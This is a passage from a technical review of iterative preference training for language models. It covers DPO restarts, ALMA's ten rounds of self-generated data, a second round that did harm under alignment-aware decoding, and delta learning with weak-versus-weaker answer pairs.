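With $c=0.5$ and a starting value of 1, the trait grows to 3.4 after three cycles if training continues and shrinks to 0.13 if it restarts. Restarting protects the model only while $c$ is below 1. If the trait is measured in log-probabilities, an ideal DPO round on these pairs gives $c=1/\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the trait should grow even with restarts. The actual runs used one pass over only 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, which presumably kept $c$ small. With 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, a trait grew despite restarts, though it stopped growing after the second cycle. Restarting might therefore give less protection to a company that trains on far more data.

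Growth sometimes came with a loss of coherence. GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers, still rated most of the optimistic models as coherent. But in three runs with a small $\beta$ and more pairs, coherence fell sharply, and the model's choice of next words narrowed after the second or third cycle. The mystical model's coherence score stayed fairly high while its answers turned into strings of very short, repetitive sentences, a problem that a judge giving only an overall score could easily miss.

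The experiment changes the starting checkpoint and the reference together, because each cycle uses its starting checkpoint as the reference. It also measures each trait with only 12 prompts and does not measure general quality. But the calculation also applies to useful changes, so something else must preserve the progress after a restart. The reward model did this in the simulation of four RLHF rounds, and the training data can do it too.

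### Ten rounds with new prompts and accumulated data

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) started with the base model Llama 3 8B, 5,000 SFT examples and 4,000 human ratings of answers. It used the base model to generate 100 million prompts and trained a copy of that model as the annotator. Each round then had four steps.

1. They drew 50,000 unused prompts from different clusters, so that rare kinds of question appeared as well as common ones.
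2. Three models wrote 200 answers per prompt between them: the latest model and two early SFT models trained with different random seeds.
3. The annotator chose the best answer.
4. They restarted from the base model and trained it by SFT on the chosen answers from all rounds so far, together with the original examples.

The annotator's scores had to separate 200 answers, and whole numbers would have produced many ties. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore averaged the scores from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability the annotator gave it, which produced scores such as 9.21. This raised the annotator's accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 66.9% to 84.6%.

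They also ran five rounds with DPO, pairing the best answer with a random one. The table gives average scores from Armo, a separate reward model, over five sets of chat prompts.

| Method | After first SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on best answers | 7.78 | 7.89 | 7.99 | 8.07 | 8.15 | 8.20 | 8.34 |
| DPO | 7.78 | 7.99 | 8.03 | 8.07 | 8.12 | 8.16 | – |

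SFT on the best answers improved the model over ten rounds, but the last five rounds added only a third as much as the first five. DPO made over half its gain in round one and then added about 0.04 per round. These later gains are small, and Yasunaga and colleagues give no error estimates. But if the model had stopped improving after round one, random noise would put the five DPO scores in rising order only once in 120 tries.

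Yasunaga and colleagues credit the long run of gains to new prompts, several answering models and restarts. They argue that answers to old prompts would vary too little because the model has already learned selected answers to them. Jiao and colleagues added new mathematics problems for the same reason. But Yasunaga and colleagues introduced their changes together and did only limited tests of each one separately. In one round, sampling from all three models scored 7.55 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.53 for the latest model alone, a difference far too small to detect with 80 questions. Choosing prompts from different clusters raised the Armo score by 0.10, about as much as a whole round did, but this tested the variety of prompts within a round, not the effect of reusing them. They report no comparable test of restarting.

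The amount of data also grew from about 55,000 examples in round one to 505,000 in round ten, so some of the later improvement may come from having more examples. However, adding prompts within a single round helped less beyond 50,000.

After ten rounds, the final model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, almost the same as the 22.9% of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The ten rounds started from a model without earlier preference tuning, while the three SPPO rounds described earlier started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and raised its win rate to 38.8%. The number of useful rounds is therefore a poor measure of the performance a recipe can reach.

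### A second round that did harm

Restarting does not help if the new training data get worse or contain no new information. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, developed a way to exaggerate what DPO has taught a model. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the most likely next token. Their method instead picks the token whose probability DPO raised most in relative terms:

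$$\log\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v\,|\,\text{text so far}) - \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v\,|\,\text{text so far}).$$

It considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token, because the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. In one comparison, human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from greedy decoding 58.7% of the time.

Berdoz and colleagues then used these answers for training. They started with a model trained with DPO on 10% of UltraFeedback or 5% of Argilla, another preference dataset. This model generated the chosen answers with the new method and the rejected ones by ordinary sampling. For the second round, a model from the first round generated new chosen answers, while the rejected ones stayed the same. The table gives win rates against the initial DPO model, with greedy decoding and a reward model as judge.

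| Training | UltraFeedback | Argilla |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, weaker version | 57.6% | 52.1% |
| Round 1, better version | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Round 2 | 49.9% | 38.4% |

The second round was also worse under the other two decoding methods, and Berdoz and colleagues recommend stopping after the first. The two versions of round one differ in whether training started from the SFT model or the DPO model. The main text labels them one way and the appendix the opposite way, so we cannot tell from their scores whether restarting is better.

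According to the main text, round two restarted from the SFT model, so damage carried over in the weights cannot explain the decline. Worse chosen answers may have caused it. On Argilla's test prompts, the new decoding method worked less well with the round-one model, beating its own earlier answers only 32.8% of the time. On UltraFeedback, it beat them 61.8% of the time, yet round two still did harm, so worse chosen answers do not fully explain the decline.

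Another likely cause is that the log-ratio contains no judgments beyond those in the first DPO data. DICE, which used the same kind of ratio to label answers, also got worse in a later round. Neither study tested whether new labels from an independent annotator would have prevented the decline.

### Pairs with a clear difference in quality

A further round may also fail because both answers in each pair are good. Comparing them then gives the model little information about how to improve, even if each would make a good SFT example. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this by controlling the difference between the answers. In a deliberately simple experiment, they treated the answer with more bold section headings as better. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

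| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

The model learned to write more headings even though the training answers had fewer than its own, because DPO followed the direction of the difference within each pair. When the paired answers did not differ, the model learned almost nothing. DPO can also overshoot, and here the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

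For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with no earlier preference tuning. The chosen answer always came from a small model and the rejected answer from an even smaller model in the same family, so no annotator had to choose between them. The next table shows the average score on 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

| Preference pairs | Average score |
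|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model scored 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train. Its answers were good enough for training because the 1.5B model's answers were clearly worse.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired answers widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than before. During these runs, the probabilities of both answers fell, as in outcome B of the example in the opening section. They suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own,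 because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

The Olmo 3 developers had a similar problem. Their model learned little from pairs in which both answers were good, so they switched to the pairs from large and small Qwen models mentioned in the opening section.

Geng and colleagues prove that weak teachers can help a stronger student in a simple case, in which every model is a direction in space that sorts points into two classes. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let this cosine be $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher whose labels are chosen and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker teacher. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions, at first raising its cosine at a rate proportional to

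$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N.$$

Here $N$ measures how closely the teachers' errors line up with the student's own, and with many dimensions it is usually close to zero. If the cosines are 0.6 for the student and 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers, their accuracies are about 70%, 60% and 53%. The useful part of $\kappa$ is $0.2\times0.64=0.13$, so the student improves even though both teachers are less accurate. For a student with a cosine of 0.9, the useful part is only 0.04, so the same difference between teachers helps a better student less.

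Models that had already been through preference tuning gained much less in these experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose by 0.6 points with pairs from older, weaker models and by 0.4 points when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, gained up to 6.2 points. This fits the idea that earlier preference tuning leaves less to gain, but the evidence is indirect because the pairs and the sets of tests differed.

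All of this work used a single round, but it matters for later rounds because self-rewarding models can lose the contrast between chosen and rejected answers as they improve. The temporal self-rewarding method, which took rejected answers from an earlier model, is closer to a direct test over several rounds. A fixed weak model might also stop being useful eventually, because the improving model would no longer make the same mistakes.

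The table lists the changes in the order described above, with the cause that each one tests.

| Change | Suspected cause of the plateau | Result | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers instead of extra epochs | Old pairs have little left to teach | Two more rounds added 21 points; extra epochs added nothing significant | Old pairs came from other models and held two highly ranked answers |
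| Length penalty | Gains come from longer answers | 50.5% after three rounds, compared with 45.5% without it | Ordinary DPO was still improving; Arena-Hard shows no gain after round one |
| Average of past models as reference | Errors build up in the reference | 38.8% in round three, compared with 23.4% | 10% of labels deliberately wrong; best setting chosen on the test |
| Restarting each DPO cycle | Faults build up in the weights | Traits mostly stopped growing | Reference changed too; no measure of general quality |
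| Restarts, several answering models and new prompts | Overfitting and too little variety | Gains over ten rounds of SFT and five of DPO | Changes made together; training data grew each round |
| New chosen answers from the model's own DPO signal | Too little preference data | First round helped, second did harm | Rejected answers stayed the same; no new labels |
| Rejected answers from a weaker model | Too little contrast within pairs | Average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4 | One round only |
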